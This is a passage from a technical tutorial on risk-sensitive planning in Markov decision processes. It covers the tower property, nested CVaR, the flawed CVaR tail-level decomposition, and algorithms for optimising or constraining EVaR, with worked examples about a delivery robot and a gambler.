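*Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) showed that this failure is almost universal. The result covers measures that are monotone, translation-invariant, law-invariant and relevant, meaning that they assign a positive risk to any cost that is positive with some probability and zero otherwise. The only such measures with the tower property are the ERMs with a constant β and their limits, expected cost (β = 0) and the worst case (β = ∞). A negative β is also possible, but it describes a risk-seeking agent.

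The relevance condition excludes one further measure, the best possible outcome, which has the tower property but ignores any accident that might not happen. Su and colleagues omit this condition when they call ERM the only law-invariant measure with the tower property. VaR does not meet the condition either, so the theorem does not cover it, but the warning-light example shows that VaR lacks the tower property.

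The proof starts with a coin toss that adds or subtracts a small amount. The measure's value for this toss determines a β. A random walk made of such tosses, stopped at suitable times, can approximate any bounded cost distribution, and the tower property extends the value for one toss to the whole walk. Law invariance then gives the same value to every cost with that distribution. Kupper and Schachermayer's proof needs an infinite horizon, but Beiglböck and colleagues show that the result already holds with two steps.

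Of the measures that qualify, only expected cost and the worst case are coherent. Additivity for independent costs helps explain why. Kupper and Schachermayer note that a measure that meets their conditions must satisfy ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) when X and Y are independent. The total of 100 independent copies of a cost then has 100 times the risk of one copy. If the measure is also positively homogeneous, their average has the same risk as a single copy, even though the average is almost always close to the mean. Expected cost satisfies this requirement because it depends only on the mean, and the worst case does because all 100 copies could take their highest value at once.

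The theorem applies to measures that must work for every cost in a model with fresh randomness at each step. In a particular MDP, planning with CVaR one step at a time may still find the best policy, but this isn't guaranteed. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) allows ERM's β to depend on time and on what the agent has observed, and shows that the tower property holds only if β is constant. So if a designer raises β near people to make the robot more cautious there, the Bellman equation is no longer guaranteed to minimise the ERM of the whole run.

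### Nested risk

Another option is to change the objective so that the Bellman equation is correct by definition. Andrzej Ruszczyński developed this approach for MDPs in 2010. A nested risk measure applies a one-step measure ρ again at every step:

V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ ρ(V(s′)) ],

where s′ is the random next state. If ρ is monotone and translation-invariant, each pass of the usual algorithm still shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. The best action depends only on the current state, so an optimal policy can be stationary.

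The difficulty is that caution accumulates from step to step. Suppose a run has two independent steps, each of which costs 1 with probability 0.1, and α = 0.1. The total is 2 in 1% of runs and 1 in 18%, so static CVaR, the CVaR of the whole run, is

(0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 1.1.

Nested CVaR starts from the second step, where the worst tenth of outcomes always costs 1. Adding this 1 to the first step's cost gives 2 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. The worst tenth of those values is 2, so nested CVaR is 2, the highest possible total. With ten such steps, static CVaR is about 2.8 and nested CVaR is 10, a total that occurs once in ten billion runs.

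Su and colleagues point out that nested CVaR can be infinite even in MDPs where every run eventually ends. The process described earlier costs 1 per step and stops with probability 0.1 after each step, so the worst 5% of outcomes at every step are ones in which it continues. Nested CVaR therefore treats the process as if it never stopped and is infinite, while the static CVaR of the total cost is about 38.

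Nested CVaR can be lower than static CVaR, so it can't serve as an upper bound on it. At the junctions, the shortcut plan has a nested CVaR of 2 and a static CVaR of 2.8. It would meet a limit of 2.5 on nested CVaR but exceed the same limit on static CVaR.

Nested CVaR also depends on when information arrives. The warning light raises the delivery robot's nested CVaR from 28 to 100, even though it doesn't affect any deliveries. Splitting one simulator time step into two may similarly change the measured risk of the same robot. After nesting, α is a tail level for each step and no longer corresponds to any fixed share of runs.

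There is still a good case for using nested risk measures. An agent that minimises static CVaR and recalculates it at every step may abandon its plan. At the start, it plans to take the corridor if it reaches A, but at A the shortcut has the lower CVaR. The agent can avoid this by tracking its accumulated cost and its original allowance. Under a nested measure, the same choice is best at both times. This consistency matters if different people will review the plan during a run, or if the agent has to replan often.

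On theoretical grounds, Beiglböck and colleagues also question law invariance, the requirement that risk depend only on the distribution of the total cost. Two costs can have the same distribution even if one becomes known early and the other only at the end, and they argue that this difference in timing can legitimately affect the risk. They propose a weaker condition, adapted law invariance, which requires two costs to have the same risk only if they have the same distribution and information about them arrives in the same way. Under mild regularity conditions, the measures that satisfy this condition and the tower property are exactly the nested ones built from law-invariant one-step measures. If the nested measure is coherent, each one-step measure is the largest of a set of weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail levels. Nested CVaR is the simplest tail measure of this kind.

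The choice of risk measure depends on what the operator has to guarantee. A limit of 30 on the worst 5% of deliveries applies to whole runs, and installing a light should not make it harder to meet. Nested risk is therefore the wrong measure for that limit, even though it is convenient to compute.

### Carrying the tail level in the state

A third approach keeps static CVaR as the objective and adds the tail level to the state. It relies on a formula by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler. Let pₛ be the probability of reaching state s after the first step. In terms of costs,

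CVaR_α(C) = max over ζ of Σ ζₛ CVaR_{αζₛ/pₛ}(C | s),

where ζ is a probability distribution over the next states with αζₛ ≤ pₛ.

CVaR's adversary changes the probability of each state from pₛ to ζₛ. If it has already made a state more likely, less of its allowance of 1/α remains for the outcomes that follow, so the tail level rises. In the two-step example, the first step costs 1 in exactly a tenth of runs. The adversary can raise the probability of those runs to 1, which uses the whole allowance and raises the tail level to 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 1. CVaR at that level is the average, so the result is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, the correct value. Nested CVaR gives the wrong value because it applies the 10% level again at the second step.

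In 2015, Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone used this formula to choose actions. Their Bellman equation has a value V(s, y) for each state s and tail level y:

V(s, y) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ max over ζ of Σ ζ(s′) V(s′, yζ(s′)/P(s′ | s, a)) ].

This looked more practical than adding the accumulated cost to the state, because a tail level always lies between 0 and 1. Researchers also expected one table of values to give the best policy for every α. A computer can store values for only some tail levels, but the method was supposed to become exact as the grid became finer.

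### The counterexample

Hau and colleagues showed that it does not. Their example has a single decision. The run starts in state s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.5 each, and the tail level is 50%. Converted from rewards to costs, so that a negative cost is a gain, the choices are:

| State | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a₁ | 50 with probability 0.4, −100 with probability 0.6 |
| s₁ | a₂ | 0 |
| s₂ | a₁ (the only action) | −10 |

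If the agent takes a₁ in s₁, the worst half of its runs consists of the 20% that cost 50 and another 30% that cost −10, which gives a CVaR of (0.2 × 50 − 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = 14. If it takes a₂, the worst half consists of the runs that start in s₁, and the CVaR is 0. Taking a₁ with probability q gives a CVaR of 14q, so choosing at random doesn't help, and the lowest possible CVaR is 0.

In the decomposition, the adversary chooses ζ, the new probability of s₁. Since α and the original probability are both 0.5, the tail level in s₁ is also ζ. For a₁, the sum in the formula is the smaller of 60ζ − 10 and 50 − 90ζ. For a₂, it is 10ζ − 10. Three values of ζ matter most:

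| ζ | Sum with a₁ | Sum with a₂ | Lower sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14 | −6 | −6 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | −40 | 0 | −40 |

To find the true CVaR of an action, the planner takes the highest value in that action's column, which is 14 for a₁ and 0 for a₂. It then chooses the lower of the two, 0. The 2015 method reverses this order by finding the lower sum for each ζ and then taking the highest of these, which is −4.

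The decomposition wrongly swaps the minimum and maximum. In the correct calculation, the planner commits to a policy and the adversary responds with the worst ζ for that policy. In the decomposition, the adversary commits to ζ first and the planner responds, so the planner does at least as well as in the correct calculation. The two orders give the same result if there is a saddle point, meaning a policy and a ζ that are each the best response to the other. This example has no saddle point. If the planner chooses a₁, the adversary's best response is 0.4, but the planner's best response to 0.4 is a₂. The adversary then does best by switching to 1, and the planner's best response to that is a₁ again.

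A finer grid can't remove this error because the method gives −4 even without rounding. Refining the grid only brings its result closer to −4.

The error is also dangerous because the exchange can only make the computed risk too low. In this example, a planner would report that a CVaR limit of −2 is achievable when no policy can meet it.

The method can also select a bad policy. Hau and colleagues give a second example, stated in rewards, with three actions and again with α = 50%. The method computes a CVaR of 100, but the policy it selects has a true CVaR of 0, and the best action would have achieved 50. They can make this shortfall as large as they like by raising one reward. Their results contradict the optimality claims of the 2015 paper and affect at least five later papers, as well as an application to motion planning for automated vehicles.

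Pflug and Pichler's formula remains correct for a fixed policy. Evaluating a policy involves only the maximisation over ζ, so there is no minimisation to exchange it with. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why others missed the problem. An engineer who has a policy from the 2015 method can check it by fixing its actions for every history and then finding its true CVaR with the formula or by simulation.

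Their finding does not affect planners that track accumulated cost, because those exchange two minimisations, which is always valid.

### EVaR fails earlier, and VaR succeeds

Ni and Lai, in *EVaR Optimization for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the same kind of Bellman equation for EVaR. They kept the rule that changes the tail level from α to αζₛ/pₛ, but limited the adversary by KL divergence. They proved that each pass of their algorithm shrinks the error by the discount factor, so it converges to a unique solution. They also claimed, incorrectly, that this solution is the lowest achievable EVaR.

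Hau and colleagues found that Ni and Lai's formula fails even for a fixed policy. In cost terms, their example has two equally likely states, with costs of 1 and 0, and α is 75%. The correct EVaR is about 0.86. The formula gives about 0.67, which is the CVaR, because a tail level cannot exceed 1, so the formula can raise the probability of the costly state only to 0.5/0.75.

The reason is that EVaR's budget covers the divergence of the first step plus the average divergence of what follows, and the adversary can divide it between the two as it likes. Ni and Lai's rule imposes one particular division. Hau and colleagues' corrected formula lets the adversary choose a separate tail level ηₛ for each state:

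EVaR_α(C) = sup over ζ and η of Σ ζₛ EVaR_{ηₛ}(C | s),

subject to Σ ζₛ [ ln(ζₛ/pₛ) + ln(1/ηₛ) ] ≤ ln(1/α).

In the example, the adversary can set both ηₛ to 1 and use the whole budget on the first step, which gives the correct 0.86. The corrected formula works only for evaluating a fixed policy, because choosing actions as well raises the same problem of exchanging minimum and maximum as in CVaR.

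VaR does decompose, for planning as well as evaluation. With the same constraint on ζ as for CVaR, the formula is

VaR_α(C) = min over ζ of max over s of VaR_{αζₛ/pₛ}(C | s).

At most a share α of runs may exceed the VaR. Here, ζ describes how the planner divides that share among the states, much as it allocates a failure budget over a run. The planner therefore chooses both the policy and ζ to reduce the same quantity, so the order of the two choices doesn't matter. The maximum over states isn't a problem, because the planner can choose the best action in each state separately. Hau and colleagues extend the formula to longer runs, where the agent has to keep track of its current tail level.

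### Which policies each measure needs

The table follows Su and colleagues, except for a correction to their entry for VaR's coherence. It shows the simplest type of policy that is guaranteed to include an optimal one. The last column assumes an undiscounted total cost and an MDP in which every run eventually ends.

| Measure | Coherent | Law-invariant | Discounted cost | Undiscounted total cost |
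|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | yes | yes | stationary | stationary |
| Nested CVaR | yes | no | stationary | stationary |
| ERM | no | yes | Markov | stationary |
| EVaR | yes | yes | Markov | stationary |
| VaR | no | yes | history-dependent | history-dependent |
| CVaR | yes | yes | history-dependent | history-dependent |

Discounting makes ERM depend on time. Under ERM's scaling rule, discounting a cost t steps away by γᵗ has the same effect as reducing β to βγᵗ. The agent therefore becomes less cautious as the run goes on, and its best action in a given state can change. Without discounting, β stays the same, so the best action in that state does too.

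EVaR lacks the tower property, but it needs no more memory than ERM because a planner can search over β and solve an ERM problem for each value. This doesn't require exchanging a minimum and a maximum.

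## How is an EVaR-optimal policy computed?

A planner can find the policy with the lowest EVaR by solving a series of ERM problems, one for each of many values of β, and keeping the best result. This works because EVaR is itself a minimum over β. The planner wants

min over π of EVaR(C) = min over π of min over β of [ ERM_β(C) + ln(1/α)/β ],

and it can swap the two minima, because either order gives the lowest value over all pairs of a policy π and a β. With β on the outside, the problem becomes

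min over β of h(β), where h(β) = ln(1/α)/β + min over π of ERM_β(C).

For a fixed β, the term ln(1/α)/β is the same for every policy, so the planner only has to minimise ERM. ERM has the tower property, so the planner can do this one step at a time. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh used this reduction for discounted costs, and Su and colleagues for undiscounted total costs.

CVaR allows the same exchange, with z in place of β, but the problem that remains is harder. The excess (C − z)⁺ depends on whether past and future costs together exceed z, so the planner has to add the remaining allowance to the state. ERM needs no such variable because an exponential turns a sum into a product:

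exp(β × (past + future)) = exp(β × past) × exp(β × future).

The past multiplies every option by the same positive number, so it cannot change which option is best.

On the last leg of its run, the delivery robot can take a corridor that always costs 10, or a shortcut that costs 30 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Under CVaR, the better choice depended on what the run had already cost, but under ERM, the corridor is better if exp(10β) is below 0.8 + 0.2 exp(30β). This holds for every β above about 0.0446, whatever happened earlier in the run.

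An EVaR-optimal policy also does not need to be random. If the agent chooses randomly between two actions, the average of exp(βC) is a weighted average of the two actions' values, so it cannot be lower than the smaller value.

### Discounted costs

With discounting, the planner needs ERM's scaling rule to move the discount factor γ outside the measure:

ERM_β(γX) = (1/β) ln E[exp(βγX)] = γ × (1/(βγ)) ln E[exp(βγX)] = γ ERM_{βγ}(X).

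Each further step brings another factor of γ, so the risk parameter at step t is βγᵗ. The Bellman equation of Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, written for costs, is

Vₜ(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ ERM_b(Vₜ₊₁(s′)) ], with b = βγᵗ⁺¹.

At β = 0 this is the ordinary Bellman equation. For any other β, the values depend on t even over an infinite horizon, so the optimal policy is Markov but not stationary.

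An endless run has no last step from which to plan backwards. The algorithm therefore treats the distant future as risk-neutral, because βγᵗ approaches zero as t grows and ERM approaches the mean. It first finds the policy with the lowest expected cost, and uses that policy and its values from some step T onwards. It then works back from T to the start with the equation above.

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on exponential averages, limits the error. If the total discounted cost can vary by at most Δ, ERM exceeds the mean by at most βΔ²/8. At step T the parameter has shrunk to βγᵀ, and discounting the error back to the start shrinks it by γᵀ again. The loss is therefore at most

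βγ²ᵀΔ²/8.

With γ = 0.9, β = 1 and Δ = 10, planning 34 steps ahead keeps the loss below 0.01. A planner that acted arbitrarily after step T could lose up to γᵀΔ, so it would have to plan 66 steps ahead for the same guarantee.

Each backward step goes through every combination of state, action and next state. With S states, A actions and a tolerance of δ, solving one ERM problem therefore takes time proportional to S²A log(1/δ).

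### Caution that fades during the run

Because β shrinks, the agent plans its later steps with less caution than its earlier ones. Suppose that γ is 0.9, β starts at 0.05, and the robot can either make a delivery with the usual risks or take a detour with a fixed cost. At the start, the delivery has an ERM of 18.6, so the robot would accept a detour with a cost up to that amount. After 15 steps, β is about 0.01 and the ERM of the same delivery is 2.7, so the robot would reject a detour with a cost of 3.

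This is correct for the stated objective. A crash after 15 steps adds only about 21 to the discounted total, so it counts as minor damage in a risk measure of that total. That may suit an investor, for whom a late loss is smaller in today's money, but not a robot that can injure someone, because a later injury is just as serious. The designer of such a robot should leave harm undiscounted or keep γ very close to 1. At γ = 0.99, β takes 69 steps to halve, compared with fewer than 7 at γ = 0.9.

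Holding β constant in the discounted equation makes the planner minimise a nested ERM, whose value no longer describes the cost of the whole run. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh tried this variant on five small problems at a tail level of 10%. On a machine-replacement problem, the EVaR of total cost rose from 6.7 to 10.0. On a river-swimming task, where higher values are better because they are rewards, it fell from 303 to 217. Performance dropped less on the other three problems.

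### Which values of β to try

The planner still has to find the best β. Following the slope of h downhill can lead to the wrong one, because the minimum of h over several policies can have more than one dip, even though h has at most one for any single policy.

Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh give an example with one decision, at a tail level of 50%. The agent can accept a certain cost of 0, or take a gamble that gains 1 with probability 0.98 and loses 2 with probability 0.02. For small β the gamble is better, and h falls to about 0.011 at β ≈ 1.07. It then rises to 0.37 at β ≈ 1.87, where the certain option becomes better, and falls towards 0 after that. A downhill search that starts from a small β stops at 0.011 and returns the gamble, although the certain option has an EVaR of 0. The error is only 0.011 here, but it would be 0.36 if the gamble lost with probability 0.05.

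Their algorithm therefore tries a whole grid of values, spaced so that the best β cannot beat the best grid value by more than δ. The argument uses the fact that ERM never falls as β rises, while the term ln(1/α)/β always does. It has three parts:

- *Below the grid.* The smallest value is β₁ = 8δ/Δ². By Hoeffding's lemma, ERM at β₁ is within δ of the mean, so a smaller β can save at most δ.
- *Between two values.* Moving up from one grid value towards the next can only save what the term ln(1/α)/β loses. The planner spaces the values so that this is exactly δ, which means that 1/β falls by δ/ln(1/α) each time.
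- *Above the grid.* The grid ends once β reaches ln(1/α)/δ. The term ln(1/α)/β is then at most δ, so there is no more than δ left to save.

Since 1/β falls in equal steps, the grid has about Δ² ln(1/α)/(8δ²) values of β. The published bound on the whole algorithm's running time is proportional to S²A (log(1/δ)/δ)². Counting the steps directly removes one of the two logarithms, but the factor 1/δ² remains, so halving the tolerance δ quadruples the number of ERM problems to solve.

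The method was fast on small problems. The planner typically solved between 20 and 50 ERM problems and took between 1 and 6.4 seconds on a laptop, whereas the method that carries the tail level in the state took between 15 seconds and 13 minutes. But the tolerances were loose. On three of the five problems, δ was a tenth of Δ, which by the formula above gives a grid of about 29 values. Reducing δ to a hundredth of Δ would require about 2,900 values.

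Solving a discounted ERM problem for β also produces values for βγ, βγ² and so on. The planner can save work by reusing these for other grid values, which adds a small error. The ERM solutions do not depend on α, so an operator who wants to compare several tail levels can solve the ERM problems once, on a grid fine enough for all of them, and then recalculate only ln(1/α)/β for each level.

### Total cost without discounting

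Without discounting, β stays constant, and Su and colleagues prove that some stationary policy then achieves the lowest EVaR of any policy, including history-dependent ones. Their result applies to transient MDPs, in which the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends is finite under every stationary policy. A delivery run that ends at the depot or in a breakdown meets this condition if no policy can keep the robot circling forever.

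The planner works with the exponential value W(s), the average of exp(βC) over runs that start in state s. For the best policy it satisfies

W(s) = min over a of exp(βc(s, a)) [ P(end | s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the states in which the run continues. The ERM from s onwards is (1/β) ln W(s). This is the exponential Bellman equation, and for a fixed choice of actions it is linear in W.

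The equation has a finite solution only if runs end quickly enough. Every step multiplies W by exp(βc), which makes it grow when the cost is positive, and by the probability of continuing, which makes it shrink. Su and colleagues require the matrix with entries P(s′ | s, a) exp(βc(s, a)), where a is the action chosen in state s, to have a spectral radius (long-run growth factor) below 1.

The proof that a stationary policy suffices starts from W = 0 and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. After k passes, W includes only the runs that end within k steps, so it never decreases from one pass to the next. If it stays bounded, it converges, and the best actions at the limit form a stationary policy. W never exceeds the best value that any policy can achieve, and the stationary policy's value converges to the same limit, so no other policy can do better. Earlier results of this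 kind required all costs to have the same sign, but this one allows mixed signs, as when a robot incurs a cost for every step and receives a reward for every delivery.

A linear program solves the equation directly:

maximise Σ W(s)

subject to W(s) ≤ exp(βc(s, a)) [ P(end | s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ] for every state s and action a.

The constraints keep W(s) from exceeding the value of any action in state s. At the maximum, W(s) equals the value of the best action, and the planner's policy is to take that action in s. If every policy has an infinite ERM at that β, the program has no finite maximum and the solver reports this.

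Repeated passes starting from W = 0 also find the solution. Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating and improving a policy, must start from a policy whose ERM is finite, and Su and colleagues know of no practical way to find one.

### When the entropic risk is infinite

Undiscounted ERM can be infinite even when every run ends. Su and colleagues show this with the earlier pair of one-state processes, where each step here has a reward of −0.2 (a cost of 0.2). One process has a discount factor of 0.9, and the other continues with probability 0.9 after each step.

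The discounted process costs 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 in every run. Its value is therefore −2 as a reward, whatever β is. The process that stops at random also costs 2 on average, but the cost varies from run to run, and

E[exp(βC)] = 0.1 exp(0.2β) / (1 − 0.9 exp(0.2β)).

This is finite only while 0.9 exp(0.2β) is below 1, which means that β has to be below ln(1/0.9)/0.2, or about 0.527.

| β | ERM with discounting | ERM with random stopping |
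|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.21 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.68 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3.66 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.06 |
| 0.527 and above | 2 | infinite |

Beyond the threshold, the exponential weight on long runs grows faster than their probability falls. If a designer set β = 0.6 by hand, this process would have infinite cost, and in a larger MDP every policy might have infinite cost.

EVaR avoids this problem because the planner chooses β. At α = 5%, the minimum is at β ≈ 0.435, which is below the threshold, and the EVaR of the total cost is about 11.0. This is higher than the CVaR of about 7.7, but finite. In any transient MDP, some small enough β gives a finite ERM, so the optimal EVaR is also finite.

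### The algorithm for total cost

The grid for undiscounted costs needs a different starting point. Hoeffding's lemma requires a limit on how much the total can vary, and a process that stops at random has no such limit. Su and colleagues test candidate values instead:

1. Choose a tolerance δ and any starting value β₀. Find the lowest expected cost and the lowest ERM at β₀. If the ERM is higher by more than δ, halve β₀ and try again.
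2. Build the grid upwards from β₀, lowering 1/β by δ/ln(1/α) each time, until β reaches ln(1/α)/δ.
3. Solve the linear program for each β in the grid to find the lowest ERM and the policy that achieves it.
4. Add ln(1/α)/β to each ERM and return the policy with the lowest sum.

The EVaR of that policy is within δ of the best possible.

The condition on β₀ has a reversed sign in the paper's Theorem 4.2. For rewards, the theorem requires the risk-neutral value to be at most the ERM value minus δ, which is impossible because the ERM of a reward never exceeds its mean. The proof and pseudocode use the version in step 1, where the ERM value at β₀ is at most δ below the risk-neutral value.

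For the one-state process with α = 5%, δ = 0.1 and a first guess of β₀ = 1, the planner halves β₀ five times, to 1/32. The grid then has about 960 values, far fewer than the paper's upper bound of about 6,600.

The planner can skip many of these values. Su and colleagues suggest a branch-and-bound search, which rules out ranges of β because ERM never falls as β rises. For instance, once the ERM alone exceeds the best sum found so far, no larger β can improve on that sum. For the delivery robot at α = 5%, the best sum is 77.0 and the search can stop at β ≈ 0.2.

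Stopping early also avoids a numerical problem. With α = 5% and δ = 0.1, the grid runs up to β ≈ 30, and the linear program would contain the coefficient exp(3000) for a crash with cost 100. Ordinary floating-point numbers only go up to about exp(709). Su and colleagues leave the effect of rounding errors on their algorithms to future work.

### Finding every useful policy at once

A fine grid wastes effort in another way, because neighbouring values of β usually lead to the same policy. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in problems with a fixed number of steps, the optimal policy changes at only finitely many values of β, called breakpoints. The robot's choice between corridor and shortcut has a single breakpoint, at β = 0.0446.

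Their algorithm, DOLFIN, searches for the breakpoints directly. It works backwards from the last step and keeps the whole distribution of future reward for each state. At a given β, it measures the gap between the best and second-best actions. A large gap guarantees that the same action stays best over a wide range of β, so the algorithm can skip that range. Near a breakpoint the gap shrinks, and the algorithm switches to small fixed steps.

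Marthe and colleagues tested DOLFIN on a shop that holds up to ten items and reorders stock over ten periods. DOLFIN found 20 different optimal policies across the whole range of β, using up to 15 times fewer ERM evaluations than a plain grid of the same accuracy.

Because the list has only 20 policies, the planner can calculate the CVaR, VaR or failure probability of each one and pick the best, so it no longer needs EVaR as a stand-in for another measure. The gain in CVaR over the EVaR policy was small. The average profit in the worst 5% of runs was 32.54 for the policy with the best CVaR on the list, 32.28 for the EVaR policy and 31.45 for the risk-neutral policy.

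The differences were larger for the probability that profit falls to a quarter of the best achievable average or below:

| Policy | Probability of a very low profit |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Best single β under the Chernoff bound | 2.3 in 100,000 |
| Best of the 20 policies | 1.3 in 100,000 |
| Best policy that tracks accumulated profit | 6 in 10 million |

As the last row shows, a policy that uses the past to track how close the shop is to the threshold fails about 20 times less often than any policy on the list. Marthe and colleagues expect this gap to be widest in problems like theirs, where the accumulated reward varies a lot at every step. They report that it can become insignificant in tasks where the agent mainly has to reach a goal.

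### The gambler's ruin

Su and colleagues illustrate their algorithm with a gambler who starts with 1 to 7 units of capital, each amount equally likely. In every round the gambler can quit and keep the capital, or bet some of it. A bet wins the amount staked with probability 0.68 and loses it otherwise. The game also ends when the gambler reaches the cap of 7 or goes broke, and going broke scores −1. They computed the optimal policy at four tail levels and simulated each one for 7,000 episodes. The figures here are rewards, so higher is better.

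| α | What the gambler does | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | quits at once | the starting capital |
| 40% | bets 1 unit if capital is above 1, otherwise quits | 1 or 7 |
| 70% | keeps betting to the end | −1 or 7 |
| 90% | keeps betting, with larger stakes | −1 or 7 |

The change between 20% and 40% comes from how EVaR treats the worst outcome. Betting one unit at a time and stopping at 1 leaves the gambler with 7 in about 74% of games and with 1 in the other 26%. At α = 20%, the worst outcome is more likely than α, so this policy's EVaR equals that outcome, 1. A gambler who quits at once ends with 1 only in the 14% of games that start with 1, so the EVaR is slightly higher, about 1.10. At α = 40%, betting has the slightly higher EVaR, 1.60 compared with 1.57 for quitting.

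These are very cautious choices. The odds favour the gambler, and betting raises the average score from 4.0 to 5.4 without any risk of going broke, yet even a tail level as mild as 20% rules it out. At the more usual 5%, both policies have an EVaR of 1, because both end at 1 in more than 5% of games.

### Replanning during a run

The best β depends on the distribution of the total as seen from the start, so an agent that recalculates EVaR midway may choose a different β and abandon its plan. This happens to the gambler at α = 40%, whose plan is to bet one unit whenever capital is above 1. If the gambler recalculates with 2 units, the planned bets end at 1 in 46% of cases, which is more than α, so their EVaR is 1. Quitting guarantees 2, so the gambler now prefers to quit.

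The adversary that defines EVaR helps to explain the reversal. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning against the worst plausible model, a single set of constraints links the adversary's changes across all periods and states. The adversary therefore has one budget, ln(1/α), for the whole run. Recalculating EVaR halfway through with the same α restores the full budget, however much the adversary has already used.

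The agent can avoid the inconsistency by storing β. The gambler's original plan uses β ≈ 0.54, and at that value ERM still favours betting with 2 units. Because ERM has the tower property, a planner that keeps β fixed and minimises ERM from the current state always stays consistent with its earlier plan. With discounted costs, it has to continue from βγᵗ instead of restarting at β. If a robot replans often, its operator should therefore give it the β from the first calculation, not the tail level α.

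## How can EVaR serve as a constraint?

Under an EVaR constraint, an agent maximizes its reward while keeping the EVaR of its total cost at or below a limit d. Because the limit keeps harm separate from reward, the operator of a delivery robot does not have to decide how many delivered parcels would offset a crash, and an auditor can check whether the robot meets the limit without knowing its reward.

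### The static constraint and its price variable

EVaR is a minimum over β, so it is at most d as soon as the expression inside the minimum is at most d for a single β. Rearranged, the condition is

E[exp(βC)] ≤ α exp(βd) for some β > 0.

The only exception is when EVaR equals d exactly and no finite β gives the minimum. One suitable β is enough to certify the limit. If the delivery robot's crashes cost 35 instead of 100, β = 0.15 would certify a limit of 30 at α = 5%, because the left side is 3.2 and the right side is 4.5.

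Suppose β is fixed and R is the total reward of a run. With a multiplier λ on the constraint, the planner maximises

E[R] − λ ( E[exp(βC)] − α exp(βd) ).

The last term does not depend on the policy, so what remains is to maximise the average of R − λ exp(βC). The penalty λ exp(βC) builds up as a product over the run. The planner can therefore track it with one extra state variable m, which starts at λ and is multiplied by exp(βc) after each step with cost c. The Bellman equation is

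V(s, m) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, m exp(βc(s, a))) ],

with a final value of −m when the run ends. If the number of steps is fixed, V also depends on the time.

The variable m scales the penalty for further cost, and it rises with every cost the agent incurs. Suppose β = 0.05, λ = 1, and the delivery robot can finish its run with one extra parcel. The parcel earns a reward of 1 but has a 20% chance of adding 30 to the cost. Accepting it raises the expected penalty by m × 0.2 × (exp(1.5) − 1), or about 0.70m. If the robot has incurred no cost so far, m is 1, the expected penalty is 0.70, and the robot accepts. After a delay with a cost of 10, m is 1.65, the expected penalty is 1.15, and the robot declines.

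When EVaR is the only objective, past costs do not affect the best choice, so Su and colleagues need no extra variable. Using EVaR as a constraint brings in a reward that does not grow with m, so the balance between reward and risk shifts during the run.

The shape of the penalty differs between constraints, and so does the behaviour of an agent that has already had a bad run:

| Limit on | Penalty for one more unit of cost |
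|---|---|
| Expected cost | λ, whatever has happened |
| Probability that C exceeds ℓ | zero, except for the unit that takes C past ℓ |
| CVaR, with threshold z | zero below z, λ/α above it |
| EVaR, with β fixed | about λβ exp(β × cost so far) |

Only the EVaR penalty keeps rising for as long as costs accumulate.

### Searching over λ and β

One table of V covers every λ, because λ is the starting value of m. The planner minimises V(s₀, λ) + λα exp(βd) over λ, where s₀ is the initial state. For a fixed β, this finds the best achievable reward, because expected reward and E[exp(βC)] are both linear in the visit frequencies of the enlarged state. The problem is then an ordinary constrained MDP, so the best policy may have to randomise.

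The planner still has to search over β. A multiplier cannot replace this search, because a random mixture of two acceptable policies can exceed an EVaR limit. For example, a policy that always costs 30 and the delivery robot with a crash cost of 38.5 each have an EVaR of 30 at α = 5%, but a coin toss between them has an EVaR of about 35.5. The two policies meet the limit of 30 at very different values of β, and no single β meets it for the mixture.

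Searching over a grid of β values solves this, much as it did for the EVaR objective. If costs are never negative, β must be at least ln(1/α)/d, so the grid can start there, with the same spacing and end point as before. Every policy found this way meets the limit d, and the best of them has a return at least as high as that of any policy with an EVaR of at most d − δ, where δ is the tolerance. The grid has d/δ values, so a limit of 30 and a tolerance of 1 require 30 values.

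An EVaR limit can be very strict. In the earlier example with two routes, the fast route delivers 10 parcels but sometimes ends in a crash, while the slow route delivers 6 without crashing. With an EVaR limit of 30 at α = 5%, the robot may take the fast route in only about 4 out of 10,000 runs.

### Why the policy must keep the extra variable

Kumar, Bhat and colleagues (2022) address the case of a fixed β in *Approximate Solutions To Constrained Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, which studies limits on E[exp(βC)] for discounted costs alongside limits on expected cost. They truncate the infinite horizon to T steps and adjust the limits to account for the costs after step T. They then add to the state a variable that starts at 1 and is multiplied by the exponential of each discounted cost, which is m without the factor λ, and solve a linear program over the enlarged state.

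The extra variable can make the state space very large. With 10 states and 3 actions, this variable can take up to 24 million values after five steps. It would take far fewer if costs were not discounted and were all multiples of a common unit.

Kumar and colleagues finish by averaging the solution over the extra variable to obtain a policy that depends only on state and time. This averaging can break the constraint, as an example in Ghosh and Moharrami's *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP* (2025) shows. In the example, an agent collects both a reward and a separate quantity called utility, and the entropic value of its total utility must be at least 1. The agent first passes through one of two equally likely states, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other a utility of 1. Both lead to the same final state, where the agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a utility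 of 1.

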